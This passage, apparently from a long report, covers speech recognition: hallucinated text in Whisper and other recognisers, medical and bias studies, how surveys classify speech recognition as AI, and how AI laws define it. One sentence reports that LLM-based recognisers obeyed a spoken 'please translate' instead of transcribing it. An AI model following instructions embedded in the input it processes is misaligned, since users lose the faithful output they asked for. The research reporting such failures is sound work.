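| With a trigram language model | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Best of the five candidates, chosen with the answer known | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| Corrected by GPT-5.1 | 8.9% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.1 did better than a perfect choice among the recogniser's candidates would have, so it must have supplied correct words that the recogniser had missed, much as the native speaker does in Pierce's example of the noisy train. It cannot have memorised the sentences in the last column, because half came from a storybook with no electronic version and a native speaker wrote the rest for the study. A smaller LLM, Qwen3-8B, made the transcripts of the volunteers' recordings slightly worse, presumably because its Frisian was too poor.

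The comparison with the trigram model is limited because that model learned from only 3,921 Frisian sentences, while GPT-5.1 learned from an enormous collection of text. GPT-5.1's advantage may therefore come from its larger training set, without requiring anything that Pierce would have called intelligence. On the volunteers' recordings, it corrected 1,751 errors but introduced 422 new ones.

Knowing what a conversation is about, which Pierce also considered important, helps current recognisers, but not always by much. IT之家's *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that giving its GPT-Transcribe model written context raised the share of semantically correct answers from 41.6% to 45.2% on a test designed for this purpose.

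Pierce was right that sound alone is not enough, and every successful recogniser has had some model of the language. He overestimated how much else a machine would need. Error rates on most kinds of English speech had fallen far before recognisers contained LLMs, and an LLM adds little when there is plenty of transcribed speech to train on. It helps most where such speech is scarce, as in Frisian. Even then, predicting likely words seems to matter more than deliberate reasoning. NVIDIA recommends switching off Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe's optional reasoning mode for plain transcription.

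## What the method tells you about a recogniser's errors

Knowing how a recogniser works helps to predict its mistakes. A statistical recogniser can only write words from its dictionary, and each word must match a particular stretch of sound. Its wrong words therefore tend to sound like the right ones, as when it writes "wreck a nice beach" for "recognise speech". It may write a short word where somebody coughed, but a whole sentence over silence would score badly, because every speech sound in the sentence would have to match the silence.

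An encoder-decoder doesn't have to account for every frame, and if the sound is weak or absent, its decoder may continue with likely words. Researchers usually call the resulting text, which is fluent but which nobody spoke, a hallucination. According to *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), a hallucination differs from ordinary errors because it has no connection in sound or meaning with the speech.

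### Whisper in 2023

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service on 13,140 recordings. The recordings averaged 10 seconds and came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group.

The researchers transcribed the recordings twice, in April and May 2023. They checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the speaker had said. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second with instructions for dipping sticks in egg wash. This method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times, so the count is probably too low.

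Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. They judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful because the invented text described violence, contained false names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader. The last category includes "Thanks for watching", so "harmful" covers a wide range. Still, invented text can mislead readers more than an ordinary error. Someone who reads "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but readers often can't tell that a sentence was invented.

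Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of those of the control group. People with aphasia paused more. On average, 41% of the length of their recordings contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. A statistical analysis that allowed for age, education and other differences also linked invented text to longer pauses. But recordings with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest, 29% against 26%, so pauses are at most part of the explanation.

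By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. The researchers found none in transcripts of the same recordings from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other companies and could not reveal recordings on which only another service would fail.

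### Newer models

Other companies' recognisers do invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA models on 57,390 segments of earnings calls. Annotators then listened to 3,611 segments where the models disagreed strongly. Every model invented text in 21 to 44% of these segments.

The sample was deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. They do set a minimum for the whole collection. Even if none of the unchecked segments contained a single such error, the annotators' findings would amount to between 1.3 and 2.6% of all segments, depending on the model. (This includes a few cases where a model repeated real words over and over.)

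Parakeet, one of the NVIDIA models, is a transducer, a type of model that processes a recording in order. It still invented text, but ten stock phrases accounted for 83% of that text, compared with an average of 55% for all seven models. "Thank you" and "okay" were among the most common phrases overall.

How often a recogniser invents text depends heavily on the recordings and on what the researchers count. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper on recordings without speech, where the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test of the same kind with a lower rate of invented text. For the LLM-based recogniser Qwen3-ASR, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) gives a rate for noise, and *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) gives rates for speech.

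| Recogniser | Recordings | What counted as invented text | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | silence with faint room noise | any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Whisper large-v3 | the same | any words | 61.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | music | any words | 97.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | non-speech sounds, 2025 test | any text | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | noise | any text | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | speech that switches between languages | a transcript over 50% too long with no correct words | 0.345% |
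| Qwen3-ASR | English speech | the same | 0.014% |

The highest rate for Qwen3-ASR is 1,800 times the lowest. The strict definition in the last two rows does not count an invented sentence that follows a correct one, as in most of Koenecke and colleagues' examples. Even under a single definition, the rate varies with the audio. In tests of two other speech models, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found little invented text on parliamentary speeches but rates of up to 20% on noisy telephone calls.

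Recognisers built on LLMs can also make errors that come from the LLM's other abilities. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which these recognisers translated part of a sentence that mixed Chinese and English, or obeyed a spoken "please translate" instead of transcribing it. The cases came from four models, including Qwen3-ASR, even though its developers had trained it to ignore instructions in its prompt. The researchers selected the cases because they contained these failures, so the collection doesn't show how common the failures are.

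### Medical consultations

Doctors increasingly use speech recognition to write up consultations, where an invented symptom or drug could be dangerous. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 recognisers on several kinds of speech, including mock consultations between doctors and patients. An LLM, GPT-4o mini, compared each transcript with the correct text and decided whether it contained invented text. These are some of the results:

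| Recogniser | Design | Audiobooks: word error rate | Audiobooks: invented text | Consultations: word error rate | Consultations: invented text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | encoder-decoder | 2.2% | 0.3% | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| SeamlessM4T large | encoder-decoder | 3.4% | 0.5% | 44.5% | 27.4% |
| HuBERT | encoder only | 2.2% | 0.1% | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | built on an LLM | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 22.8% |

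All four recognisers look safe on audiobooks, but on consultations their rates of invented text range from 4.5% to 27.4%. The lowest and highest rates both come from encoder-decoders, so the broad type of design is not enough to predict how a recogniser will do in a clinic. Word error rate isn't enough either, since Qwen2-Audio had fewer wrong words than HuBERT but almost twice as much invented text.

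The figures are rough. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator in 60% of cases, while two human annotators agreed in 71%. HuBERT has no decoder that writes fluent text, so its 12% probably consists largely of garbled words that GPT-4o mini mislabelled as inventions.

Healthcare Brew (2024) warned that invented text could lead to inaccurate patient records. In many medical products, an LLM summarises the transcript, and the summary may leave out an invented sentence or make it look more credible. Tests of transcripts therefore cannot show how many invented sentences end up in a patient's record.

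### When a better recogniser is less useful

Some errors hide a speaker's mistakes. If a language learner reads "joking" aloud but pronounces it "soking", a recogniser that writes "joking" has produced the intended word, which lowers its word error rate. But a teacher would want to know about the mispronunciation.

*Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 900 recordings of non-native speakers reading English sentences. A recogniser transcribed each recording, and an LLM compared the transcript with the original sentence to find mispronounced words. The researchers used two LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

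| Recogniser | Word error rate | Mispronounced words found, with Llama | Mispronounced words found, with Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small | 10.5% | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Whisper Medium | 8.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Whisper Large | 6.4% | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 16.4% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 8.4% | 11.8% | 4.5% |

Within each family, the system found fewer mispronunciations when it used a more accurate recogniser. Liu and colleagues suspect that better recognisers silently correct the learner because they handle unusual accents well. They also suspect that Whisper's decoder favours ordinary English; these versions of wav2vec 2.0 have no decoder. The table slightly supports this second explanation, because the system found somewhat more mistakes with wav2vec 2.0 Large than with Whisper Medium, although their word error rates were nearly the same.

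Statistical recognisers, like neural networks, can silently correct a speaker's words. If "soking" isn't in its dictionary, a statistical recogniser can't write it and would have to choose "joking" or some other real word. A network that writes single letters can at least spell out the sounds.

The learner's mistakes are still present in the recording, and a network can learn to report them. Liu and colleagues connected Whisper Large's encoder, the part that analyses sound, directly to Llama and trained the combination on about 2,700 examples of pronunciation feedback. It found 87.7% of the mispronounced words, although about half the words it flagged were pronounced correctly. With this training, larger Whisper encoders gave better results, the reverse of the pattern in the table. The task the system was trained to do mattered more here than whether it contained a powerful neural network.

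### Correcting Frisian transcripts

Users may want likely mistakes in a Frisian transcript corrected. GPT-5.1 removed about a third of the errors in the West Frisian test described earlier. But the test sentences are public, so the model might have been trained on them and reproduced memorised answers, a problem known as data contamination.

To check whether GPT-5.1 was relying on memorised answers, Hao and colleagues also tested it on recordings of unpublished sentences. It reduced the word error rate by 35% on these recordings and by 34% on the public ones. It corrected 43% of the individual errors in the unpublished set and 45% in the public set. Memorisation should have made it clearly better on the public sentences, so memorisation probably explains little of the improvement.

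GPT-5.1 improved 55% of the unpublished sentences and made 7.5% worse. It was least reliable with extra words, removing 140 but adding 89 new ones. The researchers had told it to correct grammatical errors, which was reasonable for speakers reading prepared sentences. In an interview or a court hearing, the same instruction could change the record of what someone said.

### Error gaps between groups of speakers

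Koenecke had earlier led a study of unequal error rates, published in 2020. According to Digital Watch's *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*, the researchers tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* adds that the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers, but in fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

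The gap in error rates was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. The researchers blamed the acoustic models and recommended more varied training data.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, looked for such gaps in nine newer recognisers. In one test, Americans from seven ethnic groups read the same set of prompts, so the choice of words again could not cause the differences. The word error rates for five of the recognisers were:

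| Recogniser | Design | White speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | encoder only | 26.3% | 41.6% | 28.7% | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | encoder-decoder | 9.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | built on an LLM | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen | built on an LLM | 4.9% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| Granite Speech 8B | built on an LLM | 7.6% | 12.1% | 6.1% | 1.6 |

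All nine recognisers had their highest error rate for Black speakers, though for Whisper large-v3 the difference from white speakers was within the margin of error. Qwen3-ASR had the lowest error rate for Black speakers but one of the widest relative gaps, because it made so few errors for white speakers. The 2020 study used spontaneous interviews, which are harder to transcribe than read prompts, so its figures can't be used to measure how much recognisers have improved since.

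Ginjala and colleagues conclude that LLMs do not increase racial bias, because the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest was smaller for Granite than for any version of Whisper. This conclusion depends on the measure, since the gap between Black and white speakers was wider for Granite and Qwen3-ASR than for Whisper large-v3. None of the types of design tested removed the disadvantage for Black speakers.

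On Indian-accented English, Whisper Medium had an error rate of 13.2%, while the larger Whisper large-v3 had 19.0%. About half of the larger model's errors were inserted words. Many came from endless repetitions, but in one case it turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 7.8% on the same recordings.

### Design, training data and the label "AI"

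Ginjala and colleagues also silenced 30% of each recording and counted the words each model inserted. Whisper Small inserted 51,797, 86% of them in repetitions. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353, with hardly any repetition. Granite Speech 8B, which is also built on an LLM, inserted 10,187, about half of them in repetitions. The researchers attribute this to its encoder, which compresses the sound much more before passing it on. That is plausible, but the models were also trained on different data, and the experiment could not separate the effects of data and design. Wav2vec 2.0, which has no decoder, mostly produced garbled words and hardly ever repeated itself.

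Zolkepli's comparison shows the effect of training data more clearly. Malaysian developers had continued training a fast version of Whisper on a mixture that included recordings without speech. The network's design stayed the same, but the share of non-speech sounds for which it wrote words fell from 80.7% to 9.3%. It also began to miss real speech. Its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 10.6%, so it had apparently learned to write less in general, not just to recognise silence.

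Zolkepli then trained Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech and on artificial voices saying the phrases it tended to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recognised those phrases more often when somebody really said them. It still wrote words for nearly half of the recordings in a collection of real audio without voices.

Training data also limits what we can conclude from a good test result. In the earlier comparison with Whisper, a wav2vec 2.0 model did well on audiobooks, which it was trained on, and badly on other speech. Atwany and colleagues found that invented text also became more common as test recordings differed more from audiobooks, with a correlation of 0.91.

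You can learn almost none of this from the label "AI". If AI means learning from data, the label covers both Tangora, which was limited to a 20,000-word dictionary, and Whisper, which can output a recipe that nobody dictated. Even a narrower definition, that AI uses neural networks, covers both wav2vec 2.0, which tends to garble unclear speech, and Whisper, which may replace it with fluent sentences. Someone who sees "AI transcription" on a product today can reasonably guess that it uses a neural network and might invent text. But a hospital choosing a recogniser would learn far more by asking whether it has a decoder that generates text and what recordings it was trained on, and by testing it on real consultations, including the pauses.

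## 2018–2026: how surveys, official statistics and laws classify speech recognition

A hospital can choose a speech recogniser without deciding whether it is AI, but it needs an answer when it completes a government survey on AI use or works out its duties under a law on AI systems. Between 2018 and 2026, pollsters, statistical offices and lawmakers had to decide whether speech recognition counts as AI. They mostly included it, but the share of people or firms counted as using AI often depended on a few words in a survey question.

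### What researchers and the public call AI

In 2019, Krafft and colleagues showed 98 AI researchers pictures and descriptions of six technologies. For each, the researchers rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was based on AI. They received no definition. These are the shares who agreed at least somewhat:

| Technology | Researchers who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
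| Automated licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Siri was rated highest, at 93%, but it does more than transcribe speech. It also interprets the request, finds an answer and speaks it. A researcher who regards only the interpretation as AI would still agree that Siri is based on AI. Anyone who counts transcription as AI should also count an assistant that includes it, so transcription alone would probably be rated no higher than 93%.

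Licence plate readers are a closer match to speech recognition. They turn a picture of letters and numbers into text, much as a speech recogniser turns sound into text, and they don't hold a conversation. Four in five researchers called them AI, so a large majority would probably say the same of a dictation program. The researchers were volunteers, mostly from AI mailing lists, but a second group of 108, recruited through social media and personal contacts, gave similar answers.

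Members of the public were less sure. A 2018 survey of American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included an experiment with ten technologies (Appendix B). One group ticked those they thought "use artificial intelligence", while other groups did the same for machine learning and for automation. Each group had about 500 people.

| Technology | Uses AI | Uses machine learning | Uses automation |
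|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% | 59% | 64% |
| Virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa | 63% | 59% | 67% |
| Smart speakers such as Amazon Echo | 55% | 47% | 61% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% | 35% | 44% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 33% | 45% |

More than twice as many people ticked virtual assistants as Google Translate. Both relied on neural networks by 2018, so the method can't explain the difference. People seem to have responded to whether a product talks or behaves like a person. The gap between assistants and smart speakers is also odd, because the main purpose of an Amazon Echo is to run the assistant Alexa.

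Later in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe explained AI to respondents with examples drawn at random from a list that included translating over 100 languages. They evidently regarded translation as AI, but 71% of the people they had asked did not tick Google Translate. Some of them may have left the box unticked because they didn't know whether it uses AI.

Neither survey asked about dictation or captions. Transcription, like Google Translate, converts language from one form to another without replying, so the share of people calling it AI might well have been closer to 29% than to 63%.

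### Siri changes its method

Siri also shows how little a product's name reveals about its method. It grew out of an AI project that DARPA funded at the research institute SRI, and Apple built it into the iPhone in 2011. The journalist Steven Levy reported in 2016 that Apple had moved Siri's speech recognition to neural networks for American users on 30 July 2014, and for the rest of the world a few weeks later. Apple continued to use some older techniques, including hidden Markov models. It did not publicise the change at the time or rename the product.

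Siri's recogniser became AI on that day in July if AI means using a neural network, but it had always been AI if the definition is based on learning or on the task. Both surveys took place after the switch, so they can't be used to check whether anyone's opinion depended on it. Probably not many members of the public knew about the switch.

### Smart speakers in Pew's 2026 survey

In the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) present smart speakers as one of the ways AI has entered American homes. Of the 5,119 adults they surveyed in February 2026, 35% had a smart speaker, 18% an AI doorbell, 13% an AI vacuum cleaner and 11% an AI thermostat.

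However, Pew did not ask about every device in the same way. It first asked whether people had a thermostat, and 90% did. It then explained that some thermostats use AI to learn heating and cooling patterns, and asked the owners whether theirs did. The questions on doorbells and vacuum cleaners followed the same two steps. For speakers, Pew asked only whether people had "a smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo or Apple Homepod", without mentioning AI. The 35% is therefore a good estimate of how many people own a smart speaker, but Pew, not the owners, classified the speakers as AI. If the 2018 results still held, many owners would not have classified them that way.

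Before 2026, Pew introduced its survey question about how much people had heard of AI by explaining that AI learns human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Pew dropped this explanation in 2026. The share who had heard a lot was 47% in June 2025 and 48% in February 2026, so the change made little visible difference, although growing awareness of AI could have masked a small effect.

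Pew also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%. Virtual assistants got 2%. Pew reported no category for dictation or transcription, though 16% of the answers went into "other". These results don't contradict the earlier surveys, because a person can regard something as AI without thinking of it first. But they suggest that few people will think of speech recognition when a questionnaire in 2026 asks about "AI" without giving examples.

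### A bound from the 2018 business survey

Economic policy draws on business surveys, which can cover speech recognition without classifying it as AI. The 2018 Annual Business Survey asked 850,000 American firms which advanced technologies they used to produce goods or services, but did not mention AI. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) later grouped five of the technologies as AI: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. It found that 5.8% of firms had used at least one of them in 2017.

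How much of that figure depends on counting voice recognition? Tech Brew's *Review of U.S. Census Data Finds Low AI Adoption Rates* lists the shares for the individual technologies, from an earlier paper on the same survey:

| Technology | Firms using it |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 2.8% |
| Voice recognition | 2.5% |
| Machine vision | 1.7% |
| Natural language processing | 1.2% |
| Automated guided vehicles | 0.8% |

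Leaving out voice recognition would remove only the firms that used it and none of the other four:

AI use without voice recognition = 5.8% − share of firms that used only voice recognition

The published figures don't include that last share, but we can calculate its limits. Without voice recognition, the total would still be 5.8% if every firm that used it also used another of the technologies, and 3.3% (5.8 − 2.5) if none did. Counting voice recognition as AI therefore added somewhere between none and 43% of the AI users. The five shares add up to 9.0%, well above 5.8%, so many firms used more than one technology, but we can't tell from this whether the firms with voice recognition were among them.

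The subtraction assumes that both percentages refer to the same set of firms, which is not quite true. McElheran and colleagues note that the number of missing answers varied by technology, and they put machine learning at 2.9% rather than 2.8%. Their paper alone gives a safer lower limit of about 2.9%, because firms that used machine learning would still count if voice recognition were excluded. The adjusted figure therefore lies between roughly 3% and 5.8%.

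Voice recognition was most common in healthcare and legal services, where people have long dictated. This pattern fits ordinary transcription better than any new kind of automation. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, caution that some of the voice recognition reported in 2018 may not have involved AI. Their caution makes sense only if AI is defined more strictly than as learning from data, because statistical recognisers had learned from recordings since the 1980s.

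The 2019 Annual Business Survey used the term "AI" in some of its questions and defined it. According to Bonney and colleagues, it found that 3.2% of firms had used AI between 2016 and 2018, just over half the 5.8% found by another survey for almost the same years. One possible reason is that firms with voice recognition or guided vehicles did not think of them as AI. But the two surveys had different samples and questions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the use of the term.

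### "Speech/voice recognition using AI"

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In the main question, the bureau originally asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and gave four examples: machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. It also linked to a definition of AI as systems that can do tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", including speech recognition. By this wording, any firm that used a dictation program for its main business should have answered yes.

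From December 2023 to February 2024, the Bureau added a supplement with a list of 17 AI technologies and uses. One was "Speech/voice recognition using AI", which implies that some speech recognition does not use AI. An earlier draft, *Proposed Supplement Questions*, had only "Speech/voice recognition". The final version also added "using AI" to text analytics, data analytics and marketing automation, but not to machine learning, neural networks or biometrics.

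The questionnaire's main question therefore gave speech recognition as an example of AI, while the supplement treated it as a technology that might or might not use AI. A law firm with a dictation program could answer the main question by looking at the examples. To answer the supplement, it had to know how the program worked or how the seller described it. But when the Bureau tested the questions in 2023, some respondents worked in accounting and knew little about their company's technology. The most common difficulty was deciding what counts as AI.

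Among the firms that reported any kind of AI in the supplement, 15.9% ticked speech recognition, but only 13.6% ticked machine learning. By then, nearly all commercial speech recognisers and most of the other products on the list had been built with machine learning, so firms evidently classified their software by what it did rather than how it worked.

A rough calculation suggests that many firms using speech recognition did not report it because the question asked about "using AI". The main question found that 5.4% of firms used AI in February 2024. If 15.9% of those had speech recognition, that is about 0.9% of all firms, compared with the 2.5% that reported voice recognition in 2018, when they were not asked about AI. Speech recognition is unlikely to have become rarer in those six years. The comparison is imperfect because the supplement covered six months of use and the main question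 only two weeks, so the supplement may have found more AI users. But for speech recognition to reach 2.5% of all firms, about 16% of firms would have had to use AI, three times the share found by the main question.

### The break of November 2025

The US series changed again in November 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS Core Questionnaire V4* had asked about AI "in producing goods or providing services". The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), which includes a new supplement, asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions". Voice recognition is still one of the four examples.

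For example, a building company whose office manager dictates letters to a computer could reasonably have answered no before the change, because dictation is not part of building houses. Under the new wording it should answer yes, because administration is a business function. The company would then be counted as a new AI user even though its use of the software had not changed.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, with 19.8% using it in the last two weeks of that period. Much of the rise from 5.4% in early 2024 must be real, given how quickly chatbots spread in those years. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later survey question covers far more kinds of use.

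*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on the new supplement, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A larger share of firms, 23%, had workers who used AI for their own tasks. The paper notes that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it. An employee who transcribes meetings with a phone app may be one such case.

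The new supplement asks about 15 business functions, such as finance and customer service, and about tasks such as writing and data analysis, instead of listing technologies. The 2018 calculation therefore can't be repeated with current data. Speech recognition now counts towards the American total, but its share can't be determined from the published questions.

Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, counts a firm as using AI if it uses at least one technology on a list. In 2024 the list had seven entries, including the conversion of spoken language into a machine-readable form. The questionnaire labels them as AI technologies, so a firm does not have to decide whether its dictation program qualifies. That year, 13.5% of firms with ten or more employees used at least one of the seven, and 4.8% used speech recognition. Without speech recognition, the total would have been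 between 8.7% and 13.5%, depending on how many speech recognition users also used another technology on the list. The overall share rose to 20.0% in 2025.

Both approaches are defensible, but they measure different things. Eurostat's list measures how many firms use certain technologies, while the American supplement of 2023 measured how many firms used speech recognition and also regarded it as AI. This difference affects comparisons between American and European adoption, as does Eurostat's exclusion of the smallest firms.

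### Three recognisers under the EU AI Act

A company that misclassifies a product under the European Union's AI Act of 2024 may break the law, whereas a survey respondent who misclassifies a dictation program slightly distorts a statistic. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after its release, but it doesn't have to.

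Every recogniser turns sound into text without a person guiding each step, so whether it meets the Act's definition depends on the word "infers". According to the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules set entirely by people. The preamble names machine learning and approaches based on logic or encoded knowledge as techniques that make inference possible. In February 2025 the European Commission published more detailed, non-binding guidelines, which stress that each system needs its own assessment.

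Applied to three generations of recogniser, the definition works out roughly as follows.

Audrey, the digit recogniser of 1952, was a template matcher that compared each word with ten patterns engineers had built into its circuit. It followed a fixed procedure and learned nothing, so it would almost certainly fall outside the Act. Voice dialling on older mobile phones is a less clear case. The phone stored the owner's recording of each name and dialled the number whose recording sounded most like what the owner said. Its patterns came from data, but it did not generalise from them. The guidelines exclude traditional problem-solving techniques that rely on fixed rules or pattern recognition instead of learning from data, as well as very simple statistical predictions. A regulator could probably exclude voice dialling on either ground, though the text does not settle the matter.

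The Act should cover statistical recognisers such as Sphinx and Tangora, because they estimated millions of numbers from recordings and text, which is machine learning in the Act's sense. The guidelines exclude some systems that use well-established methods such as logistic regression to speed up or improve mathematical optimisation. A seller might invoke this exclusion because a log-linear HMM, which can give exactly the same answers as a Gaussian HMM, uses much the same mathematics as logistic regression. But a recogniser does more than speed up or improve optimisation, since it picks one sentence out of countless possible ones.

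**An end-to-end recogniser.** Whisper and Qwen3-ASR learned nearly everything they do from data. They clearly meet the definition.

Hearsay-II would also qualify, because it reasoned with encoded knowledge of syllables, words and grammar. The Act therefore covers the work of both sides in the 1980s dispute, the programmers who wrote rules and the statisticians who took pride in not doing AI. It distinguishes systems that infer from systems that carry out fixed instructions. Gaussian mixtures and neural networks both count as systems that infer, so a company cannot avoid the Act by going back to an older kind of recogniser.

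### What the Act requires

Meeting the definition has few consequences by itself. Most duties depend on what a system is for, and the Act requires very little of a program that only takes dictation. More follows when somebody builds the recogniser into something else:

- **Talking to people.** If a system converses directly with people, for instance to take telephone bookings, its provider must make sure they know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
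- **Generating text.** Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can read. There is an exception for systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A word-for-word transcript seems to fit this exception, but a summary of a meeting is a more doubtful case.
- **Detecting emotions.** The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions from their voices at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems are generally high-risk. Writing down an angry customer's words doesn't fall under these rules, but labelling the customer as angry from the tone of voice does.
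- **Making important decisions about people.** Systems that help to select job applicants are high-risk, among others. Their providers will have to manage risks, check training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties have not taken effect yet.

Suppose a company records job interviews, transcribes them and has another program rank the candidates. The Act classifies the ranking program as high-risk. The recogniser might not be, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, and its preamble includes "text and speech processing" among the examples. The exemption doesn't apply if the system itself profiles people. Errors in the transcript can affect the ranking, and recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, it may impose the strictest duties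 on the ranking program even though the unequal treatment begins in the recogniser.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. In further guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission gave a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose, even if its training used more computing power than the usual threshold. Recognisers built on large language models are harder to classify. Qwen3-ASR, for example, has narrow abilities, but its largest part is a language model first built for general use.

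These duties do not apply to a template matcher that falls outside the Act, even if it does the same job. Other laws still apply. For example, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data in the EU, however a program transcribes it.

### The OECD and American definitions

The wording of the EU's definition comes largely from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Krafft and colleagues quote the OECD's first version, from 2019, which covered machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. They recommend it because it includes technology already in use, such as licence plate readers.

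To check their finding that policymakers compare machines with people, they searched the definitions for the word "human". It appeared in 62% of the definitions in policy documents and 28% of those that researchers wrote themselves. The test is crude, because the OECD's definition contains the word in the phrase "human-defined objectives" but doesn't compare anything with human abilities.

In 2023 the OECD revised its definition, adding "content" to the list of outputs and replacing objectives set by people with "explicit or implicit" ones. It also added the requirement that a system infer how to generate its outputs, which the EU then adopted. Adding content removes a small doubt about speech recognition, because under the 2019 version one had to describe a transcript as a prediction of what the speaker said, which is accurate but not how most people would put it.

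United States statutes contain more than one definition of artificial intelligence. The definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 begins with almost the same sentence as the OECD's 2019 definition. It then adds that AI systems perceive environments, turn these perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action. A statistical recogniser arguably does all of this with sound. Audrey also perceived sound, but engineers had analysed the voices and set the patterns.

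An older American definition, in the defence authorisation act for 2019, has five alternatives. One covers systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". This task-based definition is as broad as Marvin Minsky's. Even Audrey might qualify under it, because people use perception to recognise a spoken digit. Other alternatives mention neural networks and systems that learn from data.

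The table sums up how the definitions apply to the three kinds of recogniser. The entries are interpretations of the texts, not court rulings.

| Definition | Fixed template matcher | Statistical recogniser | End-to-end recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence authorisation act for 2019 | arguably | yes | yes |
| OECD, 2019 | arguably | yes | yes |
| US Initiative Act, 2020 | probably not | yes | yes |
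| OECD, revised 2023 | unclear | yes | yes |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | probably not | yes | yes |

All five definitions give the same answer for any recogniser on sale today, and they disagree only about machines that hardly anyone still uses. Their consequences differ much more. The American Initiative Act mainly organises government research and puts no duties on the seller of a dictation program, whereas the EU's definition determines whether a set of product rules can apply.

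### The Presto order

American companies can still break the law by how they use the word "AI", because securities law forbids them to mislead investors. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets, issued an order against Presto Automation, which sold technology to restaurants. Its product Presto Voice used speech recognition to take orders at drive-throughs.

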